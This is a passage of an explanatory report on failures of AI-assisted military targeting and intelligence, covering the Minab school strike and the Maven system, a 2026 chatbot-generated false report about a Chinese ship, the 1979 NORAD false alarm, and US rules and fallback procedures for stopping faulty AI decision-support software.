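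Albergotti's sources also said that people usually review fixed targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare new satellite images with old ones, so the use of the software depends on a person first becoming suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone doubted the label at Minab, but if nobody did, nobody had a reason to request the comparison that might have shown it was wrong.

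In Bloomberg's September account, AI played a larger role. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. The officials said some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the system because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this.

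This is an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the experiment with West Point cadets did not test. It can occur even when the software gives no wrong advice. An analyst who believes that Maven checks the age of its sources may reasonably take the absence of a warning to mean the sources are current. Bloomberg did not report how many people believed Maven made this check, or whether any of them handled the Minab target.

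A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the system, told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contracts specify.

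The three accounts could all be true. People could have written and kept the wrong record, Maven could have worked as its contract required, and staff could still have trusted it to do a check that it did not perform. Palantir's denial addresses the charge that the software malfunctioned, but not the charge that people relied on it too much. Training and interface design could have encouraged the misunderstanding, and the company would share responsibility for that if it had told users, or let them think, that Maven would catch outdated intelligence. No public evidence shows that Palantir did either.

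CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the databases already carried warnings about outdated records, staff had some reason to expect the software to alert them. The warnings may not have appeared in Maven when the records were transferred. They may have appeared but been lost before the later reviewers saw the target. Senior commanders may also have known about the warnings while their staff did not. These possibilities call for different remedies, and Maven's logs for the Minab target could help distinguish them.

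Less is known about the language models in the system. The Decoder repeated earlier reports that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school or summarized its file.

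AI may have contributed most by increasing the number of targets. The Belgrade bombing shows that an outdated record can lead to a strike on the wrong building without AI. But if staff had been able to prepare only a few hundred targets in the time available, a low-priority fixed site might have waited for a later day and another check. This is speculation, because commanders might have put the naval base on a shorter list too. Still, the possibility shows why it is too narrow to ask only whether AI "chose" the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final decision on what to attack. Nothing in the public evidence contradicts him, but those people were relying on a label that they had little time to question.

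### The unpublished investigation

The evidence for American responsibility is strong even without the Pentagon's report. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school on the day of the strike, and the United States was the only country in the war using that missile. A preliminary US inquiry also concluded that American forces were responsible. President Trump has nevertheless said he does not think the United States did it. The building's conversion is equally well established, because anyone can compare the satellite images.

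Most of what has been reported about the targeting process comes from anonymous sources. The 2019 note is the best-supported detail because Bloomberg, the New York Times and the Associated Press all obtained accounts of it, though their sources may overlap. The claim that commanders bypassed warnings comes from CNN's three sources, and the claim of over-reliance on Maven comes from Bloomberg's. Other outlets have repeated both claims, but that is not independent confirmation. Some sources may also want to shift blame from their own agency to another, or from people to software.

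An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April. By early July, according to Cohen, the military had still not ordered the third stage of its usual post-strike assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence. His sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced that stage, and that the two could not run at the same time because the agencies that normally do the assessment had also been involved in the strike. That is a fair reason not to let those agencies judge blame, but someone still had to check other target records for the same fault.

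Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had let investigators interview only a handful of officers, although the war was continuing and the information might have helped others avoid similar mistakes. The Pentagon had accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike within a month. But in October 2026 advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff they intended to hold the Minab report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. By early December there was still no news of the report's release.

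A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding but could support later cases in international courts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published in March, explains that a serious violation is a war crime if the people responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. CNN's report about the bypassed warnings is therefore especially important, because a commander who saw a warning and approved the strike without a check is in a different legal position from one who never knew that a record was old.

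### Whether the changes since would have caught the error

Palantir has added functions to Maven since the strike. According to a person familiar with the work, these functions recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. Targeting experts have separately proposed automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person for review. In June, the Pentagon announced an effort of this kind using AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps on their own.

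Neither has a published test against the Minab record, so their likely effect on each failure is a matter of judgement:

| Failure | Maven's new recheck | Comparison with public maps |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed a military site | Possibly, if Maven had contrary evidence | Probably, if the map showed the school |
| The 2019 note was in an unlinked tool | Only if Maven can now read that tool | No, but it could supply the same fact |
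| The pictures were seven years old | Possibly, by flagging their age or the visible changes | Possibly, by prompting a new look |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | No, because they could bypass another one | No, for the same reason |
| Staff had too little time for 1,000 targets | Partly, by directing them to doubtful records | Partly, in the same way |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | No | No |
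| Staff assumed that Maven flagged stale data | Partly, but it could increase their reliance | No |

The map comparison is valuable because it does not depend on MIDB. It would be the fifth reviewer in the earlier calculation, the one with a separate source. It also takes few resources, and the school was not hidden. However, public listings are often wrong, and many villages have few listings. An enemy could also add a false school to the listings to protect a depot, or delete a real one to invite an attack. A listing should therefore prompt a person to look again, and a missing listing should never count as evidence that a building is military.

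Maven's recheck could find subtler problems, such as conflicting information about a building's use. But if it draws only on information already in the system, it may confirm the old label and make it look more reliable. For Minab, the most valuable change would be to connect the recheck to the tools where analysts record comments on imagery. At least two of these tools have historically had no link to the target database, and this was still a problem in June. The revised doctrine says that everyone involved in targeting should share standardized data and not rely on local databases, but also acknowledges that no single system yet allows this.

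The number of alerts also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that a program flags 8 of them along with 10 per cent of the 990 correct ones. It produces 107 alerts, of which 99 are false. At half an hour each, checking them takes about 54 hours, which seven analysts could do in a working day. That is little work for removing eight wrong targets. But reviewers may come to ignore the alerts because about 12 in every 13 are false, and two wrong targets raise no alert.

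Commanders can guard against both problems by taking a target off the strike list if its record is older than a set limit or has an unresolved alert, until a named person has checked it against a recent source. At Minab, the database's warning would then have blocked the strike until someone had made that check, provided that commanders could not waive the rule for expediency. The Pentagon could also run the new tools on the records as they stood on 27 February 2026, for Minab and the other first-day targets, and publish how many errors the tools find and how many they miss. The Minab record alone would be too easy a test, because the people who built the tools already know what is wrong with it.

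## Two false warnings caught in time, in 1979 and 2026

No reviewer caught the error in the record of the school in Minab. In two other cases, someone found the error after American forces had begun to act on false information, and nobody was hurt. On 9 November 1979, test data appeared on the screens of the US missile warning system as a Soviet nuclear attack. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components, because an analyst had relied on a chatbot. Both errors gave commanders a false reason to use force, though neither involved a list of bombing targets.

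### The false attack of 9 November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, had its warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers automatically passed warnings to other headquarters, including the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. That night the display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines.

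*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is a declassified file that contains the explanation President Jimmy Carter received. In its main document, a top-secret memorandum, Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote that a test scenario had accidentally entered the live warning display, and that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false.

Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to the declassified documents, corrects it. The simulated attack came from software for testing NORAD's 427M computers and somehow passed into the regular display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff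 that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The documents point to a weakness in how NORAD arranged its testing, because it was running software tests on computers connected to the live warning system. Its officials had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but they did not get the money. The false warning has nevertheless been blamed on one person carelessly using the wrong tape.

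Staff exposed the false attack by comparing the display with the sensor data. The Defense Support Program satellites, which detect the heat of rocket exhaust, showed no launches, and radars that should have detected the submarine missiles showed none. Brown stressed that the satellites and radars were working normally. This was essential, because a lack of detections from a broken sensor would have proved as little as the missing transponder reply from the Tornado in 2003. Some sensor data also reached Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's computers. Officers there noticed the contradictions in less than 60 seconds, and NORAD's staff began to notice them after about a minute.

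Meanwhile, the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre had called a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency telephone call one level below the one that includes the president. By Brown's account, it took less than six minutes from the first alarm to establish that there was no attack. A historical note, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes.

Ten fighters had already taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) adds that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Although Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, his classified memorandum is better evidence than a retelling 40 years later.

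The best-known story about that night is also less certain than it sounds. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates was not there and heard this from Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Brzezinski's military assistant telephoned three times, reporting first 250 missiles and then 2,200. That leaves little time between calls if the whole alarm lasted six minutes.

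### What changed after 1979

Brown told Carter that the same accident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. This rule restricted when the two systems could be connected, but they were still not physically separate. In March 1980, Hartinger listed a separate test facility among the remaining tasks. That month, testers at a new warning radar that was not yet in service ran a simulation, and the system matched one simulated target to a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

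Three more false alerts followed in May and June 1980, from a different cause. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages showing 000 missiles launched. A faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the response.

The Pentagon then took corrective measures, including a separate computer for testing, a continuous telephone conference between the three headquarters, and special alarms to prompt staff to check the reliability of each warning message. NORAD's commander now had to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions.

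After these incidents, Brown warned Carter in memoranda that some unrelated fault might cause another false alert. But he also promised, in words quoted by Time, that there was "no chance" of an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer information. That promise is harder to defend than the warning. Scott Sagan, whose study of nuclear near misses supported Perrow's theory, pointed out that a false alert could have coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis. During a missile test, the satellites would have shown a launch, and officers would have had more reason to believe the rest of the display.

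### The Chinese ship in 2026

Almost everything known about the 2026 incident comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Lillis and Cohen (2026) published the account on 18 September, months after the event, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Other outlets have mostly retold CNN's story, which does not confirm it.

During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, the chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public information and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

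Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that it came from a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its commercial voyage.

Outlook India attributes the preparations for boarding to just two of the sources, and only one source said that the report "almost started a war". That remark is a judgement about what China would have done. A boarding would probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but Beijing might only have protested.

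CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is also unknown. Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, only as a possibility. If the analyst put secret intelligence into a commercial service outside government networks, that was a separate security failure. The choice of chatbot may have made little difference to accuracy, since a former official told CNN the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

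CNN's report does not explain how officials found the error, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, and this is the most important gap for planners. A required review before the boarding might have caught the mistake, which would mean that a safeguard worked, though late. Or one officer might have thought the claim odd and telephoned the analyst, in which case the outcome depended on who was on duty.

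### Invented claims and how to trace them

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a false statement in the same confident style as a true one, which researchers call hallucination. The intelligence agencies knew about the problem well before 2026. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reports that they thought the technology should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". The error was therefore a known kind of failure, even if the military had never come so close to boarding a ship because of one.

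Press accounts call the claim about the ship a hallucination, but the word could describe two different errors. The chatbot may have invented an item, which an analyst could catch by reading the manifest. Or it may have misjudged a real item, since some industrial goods, such as high-strength steel and vacuum pumps, have both ordinary and nuclear uses. The manifest would list that item, and only someone who knew about nuclear equipment could tell that it was harmless.

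Accounts also differ on who gathered the evidence. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed the mixed intelligence into the chatbot, whereas Outlook India says the chatbot combined it. In the first account the analyst had at least handled the sources, but in the second the chatbot may have drawn on documents the analyst never opened.

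The second use of AI probably made the error harder to see. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the standard format. That trust was reasonable when an analyst had to work through the evidence to produce such a report, but a chatbot can supply the format without that work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts never questioned where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the data's origin.

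The remedy is to trace each important claim to the item that supports it. In the ship's case, the sentence about nuclear components would carry a link to the line in the manifest or the intercepted message, and a label showing whether a person or a model had written it. Before commanders acted, a second analyst would open that item and check that it supported the sentence. If the link led only to a chatbot's answer, the claim would still be unsupported.

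Tracing also shows how many sources a claim has. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes an invented missile strike in a military exercise. One AI assistant summarizes it, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend a response. The label "exercise" disappears along the way, and an officer sees three consistent documents that all come from one fictional event. This would repeat the 1979 error with text instead of radar tracks. The article proposes that exercise staff deliberately remove such labels, replay old briefings and send simulated orders towards live systems, then measure what the safeguards block.

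A claim can be false even when its source is clear. At Minab, a reviewer could have traced the military label to the official database, but the label there was years out of date.

### Comparing the checks

| | 1979 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False information | A test attack on a live display | A chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo |
| What exposed it | Satellites and radars that reported separately | A closer look at how the report was made |
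| When the check began | With the alarm itself | After aircraft had taken off |
| Time to find the error | Under six minutes, by Brown's account | Unknown |
| Required by procedure | Yes | Unknown |

Aircraft took off in both cases, so the 2026 takeoffs do not show that the check was worse than in 1979. Fighters have to launch within minutes to be useful against an attack, and commanders can recall them. But in 1979 the alarm itself started the check, and the people making it had information from outside the faulty computer. In 2026, no known procedure required anyone to ask how the report had been written. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying their output.

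The 2026 error should have been easier to catch than the 1979 one in that officials had more time, since a cargo ship moves slowly and missiles arrive within minutes. But it was harder to check, because no satellite can see inside a container and officials had no instrument that could quickly show the report was wrong. They could have asked the command in Hawaii what was actually in its intelligence, or had another analyst read the manifest without seeing the chatbot's conclusion. A boarding party would also have discovered the mistake when it opened the cargo, at the risk of a fight with the crew or with China, whereas a missile strike would have hit the ship before anyone could look inside.

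AI could also weaken the kind of check that worked in 1979. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in ordinary sensors and intelligence systems may create false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions. If one program had combined the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, an error in that program could have put the same false attack on every screen. A headquarters that adopts such a program should therefore also keep the separate feeds and staff who can read them.

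These checks protect only against mistakes by the side that has them. Soviet leaders learned of the 1979 alarm from the American press, if not earlier, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". In 2026 the news again came from the press. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who wanted China and the United States to work together on AI safety.

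### Why planners should count near misses

Accidents are usually too rare to show quickly that a safeguard is failing. Suppose that three checks each catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them, and that the first then weakens until it catches only half. For every 1,000 errors, the results would be:

| | All three checks sound | First check weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first check | 800 | 500 |
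| Caught by the second check | 160 | 400 |
| Caught by the third check | 32 | 80 |
| Not caught | 8 | 20 |

Over the first 100 errors, the expected number that nobody catches rises from 0.8 to 2, which a planner could easily put down to chance. The number the second check catches rises from 16 to 40, which is hard to miss. But the planner can see this only if people record each error and which check caught it. The error involving the Chinese ship would count as a catch at the last check before the boarding, which suggests that the earlier checks failed or did not exist.

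Near misses can also make people complacent. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Brown thought the same incident offered "considerable reassurance". Asking whether the same check would have worked in slightly worse conditions, such as during a Soviet missile test, is more useful than asking whether to feel reassured.

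### Confidential reporting in aviation and the military

Civil aviation began collecting reports of near misses after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

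The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Its staff read each report, contact the sender if they need more detail, then remove identifying details. They warn the aviation authorities about urgent hazards and publish reports in a searchable database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often errors occur, and a rise may only mean that more people trust the system.

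Armed forces already use parts of this approach in aviation. US military safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders hold separate inquiries to decide on discipline. Hartinger compared the board that studied the 1979 alarm to one that investigates an aircraft accident.

Secrecy makes the approach harder to apply to intelligence. If only six people had access to a secret source, removing the reporter's name does little to hide who wrote the report. Analysts elsewhere may use the same chatbot but lack clearance to learn how it failed. Secrecy can also hide a pattern for decades. The public did not learn of the false alert of May 1980 until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012.

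Blame has a similar effect. An analyst who expects one bad report to end their career has a reason to correct it quietly, and colleagues then never learn which question led to the chatbot's error. Distrust of the Pentagon's inspector general could make this worse. In a November 2025 letter, House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected to Hegseth's overhaul of the inspector general's office, citing experts who saw it as an attack on whistleblowers. The Democrats are Hegseth's political opponents, but people deciding whether to report an error may share the fear, whether or not it is justified.

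No defence ministry appears to have publicly described a confidential near-miss system for AI, though one could exist in secret. Public databases are a poor substitute because they depend on the press. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions and stores articles such as The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The OECD also tracks AI hazards, but these include risks that have not led to an error. One entry, the OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), concerns a speech and export controls. The case of the Chinese ship became public only because four people talked to journalists, and one of them said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

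Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to investigate the incident and publish more of what they find, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They also want standards that ensure no intelligence report contains an AI-generated error. An investigation could establish how officials caught this error. But no standard can keep out every error, and demanding perfection may discourage analysts from admitting future mistakes.

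A military version of the aviation system would need staff with security clearances outside the analyst's chain of command, and a way to warn other users without revealing the secret source. Each report should record the model and its version, the question asked, the documents behind the answer, how far the operation had gone and what stopped it. Under rules like aviation's, the analyst who trusted the chatbot about the ship could have reported the mistake without punishment, but the rules would not have protected anyone who knowingly put secrets into a commercial service.

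## The rules for stopping, overriding and working without a system

Reporting a fault protects people only if somebody can also stop the strikes it affects. If the fault is in software, staff also need a way to work without that software, or they will be under pressure to keep using it. The United States has detailed rules about failure for weapons that select their own targets, but much less detailed ones for software that recommends targets to people.

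### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 text as the latest in March 2026. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December.

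The directive is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It defines failure broadly, including human error, confusing interfaces, lost communications, coding mistakes and enemy deception. But officials need only reduce unintended engagements to an "acceptable" level while still carrying out the mission, and the directive gives no figure for that level.

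An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The downing of the Tornado in 2003 fits this definition, because the Patriot crew meant to shoot at a missile. Minab is harder to classify, because commanders intended to hit that building but not a school, and the definition can be read either way. The ambiguity matters because the directive's safeguards are built around the term and misidentification is a common cause of civilian harm.

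Human Rights Watch (2023) called the latest change to this definition potentially troublesome. It also objected that "will" had replaced "shall" throughout, because "shall" signals a legal obligation. A Pentagon official answered that the switch to "will" only followed the department's style guide.

The testing rules require realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. Developers must test any changes made after the initial operational tests to make sure the changes have not weakened critical safety features. The armed services must also watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing. A change of surroundings can reduce accuracy, as it did when Maven was used outside Afghanistan.

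Interfaces must show trained operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take. They must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This would have been useful to the director who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without thinking about the automatic mode, and before Minab, where some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

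The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A drone searching for tanks, for example, might have to leave after 30 minutes. A target list has no such limit unless somebody adds one, so a recommendation can stay on it long after the evidence is out of date. Giving every recommendation an expiry date would set a similar limit.

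Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 version added a working group to advise on whether a weapon needs approval.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles. A Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt, although Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

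### Which duties reach software that only recommends

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected but may use their own software to find and rank possible targets. The same detection model could therefore be subject to the testing rules when engineers build it into a weapon but not when it runs on a headquarters computer.

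| Duty in the directive | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon, with its own target-finding software | Separate software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing, repeated after changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interface that shows status and who does what | Yes | Yes | No |
| Break off or ask the operator when outside set limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal review | Yes | Yes | No |
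| Senior review | Yes, unless exempt or waived | No | No |

Other Pentagon rules may still require some testing or legal advice for the software in the last column. The boundary between this software and a weapon system is also uncertain in practice. In a 2020 exercise, Maven sent a message to a rocket launcher after soldiers had confirmed a target, so someone could reasonably treat the software and the launcher as a single weapon system.

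*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although the directive's definition depends on what a system does. The paper proposes covering any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In July, Just Security published a more modest proposal to tighten the definitions without overhauling them.

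The CSIS proposal would cover software that commands weapons directly, but not a system in which a person presses "approve" after 20 seconds. To address the errors at Minab, an update would have to apply the testing, monitoring and interface duties to any software that contributes to a target folder. The senior review could stay limited to autonomous weapons, since requiring six senior approvals for every targeting tool would also delay harmless ones.

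### Rules that do cover decision support

In 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles that apply to all of its AI. One principle, "governable", calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, which include oversight and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who led a GAO review of this work, told KJZZ in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is not a department instruction.

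GAO surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. If nobody monitors how the software performs, a unit can hardly know when to stop trusting it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department.

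The office responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A council meant to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department had plenty of principals but too little clarity about who was responsible for what.

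The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, also covers decision support. The dozens of states that have endorsed it agree that they should test military AI throughout its life, train users to resist automation bias, and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The declaration reaches further than Directive 3000.09, but it is not legally binding and sets no standard for how quickly a force must be able to stop or what it should do next.

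The law of armed conflict binds attackers whatever tool proposed the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty customary law, which also binds states that are not party to the treaty.

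The words "becomes apparent" limit how far this duty helps with faulty software. If staff discover that one target in ten on a list is wrong, it has not become apparent that any particular building is civilian. But the discovery casts doubt on every building on the list, so the separate duty to verify targets requires feasible checks. A commander who considers only the duty to cancel might continue until someone proves a specific mistake. Armed forces therefore need their own rule for suspending attacks on a whole group of targets when one fault could affect them all.

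### The case for moving faster

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy. It begins with the president's aim of sustaining American dominance in AI and predicts that AI will redefine warfare. The department is to become an "AI-first" force throughout.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, argues more fully for adopting AI quickly. It blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and left forces dependent on single suppliers while competitors fielded their own systems. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every use of its autonomous systems in Ukraine, so an American force that waits will fall behind in experience as well as equipment.

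The argument for speed is serious, and quick updates can also make a system safer. The correction for the Patriot's clock reached Dhahran one day too late, whereas contractors retrained Maven's models overnight in Ukraine. But an army can gain much of the experience in exercises, where CSIS wants the experiments to take place. The case for speed is also weaker when the targets are buildings that commanders could strike a day later. Frequent updates make fallback procedures more important, because each one can introduce a fault that earlier tests did not cover.

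NSPM-11 contains requirements that apply to decision support. It calls for all AI in the national security agencies to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's results and take corrective action. It also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from malfunctions, attacks and data loss. The public text attaches no duty to that term, though it promises a classified annex and further guidance. The definition also concerns systems whose performance has degraded, so it might not cover software that correctly displays an outdated record, as Maven may have done with Minab.

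Congress could fill some of these gaps by law. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reported that senators were working to regulate and restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, but judged that important gaps remained in protecting civilians. Congress often passes such measures as part of the annual defence authorization bill. That bill was apparently unfinished in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts in Congress about a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. The senators' measures are therefore best treated as proposals unless they appear in a final law.

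### What a working fallback needs

None of these rules covers what a targeting staff should do in the hour after it stops trusting its software. The staff needs a fallback procedure for that, and the first step in writing one is to decide what will trigger it. A usable trigger links something people can observe to something they must do, which the Patriot office's warning about "very long run times" did not.

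For example, analysts might recheck 50 randomly chosen recommendations by hand each day, and headquarters might stop using the list if three or more are wrong. If the software normally gets 1 per cent wrong, chance alone would stop work about one day in 72. If the error rate rises to 10 per cent, the rule would stop work on the first day about 89 per cent of the time. But it would catch a rise to 5 per cent on the first day slightly less than half the time. The staff therefore also need rules that stop work after a single event, such as a school appearing on the list, a failed data feed or a move to new terrain.

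Someone must have the authority to act on the trigger. On army firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire. The same rule would suit a targeting staff if restarting were harder than stopping. Any analyst could stop use of the target list, but only a named senior officer could resume it, after a check. Commanders would still need an exception for troops under attack, provided they had evidence against the attacker from a source other than the suspect software.

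An enemy who learned what triggers a freeze could send false signals to cause repeated halts. This risk is a reason to keep the triggers secret and to narrow each freeze as soon as staff have traced the fault. It is a weak reason to do without a freeze, because an off switch is of no practical use to a headquarters that can never stop.

The slower method that staff use when a system is stopped must not share that system's fault. NSPM-11 calls for several suppliers, and for contracts that prevent any company from disabling software that troops depend on. Losing a supplier is an understandable concern. Crootof recounts that Anthropic told the Pentagon its model Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, after which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. A second company's model would let staff keep working if they lost the first, but the error would remain if both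 models read the same outdated database. To avoid this, the slower method needs recent imagery, a map from a separate source and a local copy of the no-strike list, which the gunship crew at Kunduz did not have.

Working without the software also requires people who can still do the work, and their number can fall quickly. Suppose a third of a targeting staff moves to other jobs each year and every newcomer trains only with the software. After three years, about 30 per cent of the staff will ever have built a target folder without it, and most of them will be out of practice. The US Naval Academy met a similar problem when it dropped navigation by the stars, which it brought back in 2015 partly out of concern that satellite navigation could fail. The daily check of 50 recommendations would keep some analysts practised while measuring the software's errors. At half an hour per recommendation,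 it would take about three analysts a full working day.

Finally, preparing targets without the software takes more time. If software prepares 1,000 targets a day and people can prepare 100, stopping the software leaves the commander with a tenth of the list. A commander who has promised 1,000 strikes on the first day will be tempted to waive the freeze on the software. Planners can reduce that temptation by choosing the 100 most important targets and checking them by hand in advance.

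### A fault found after 300 approvals

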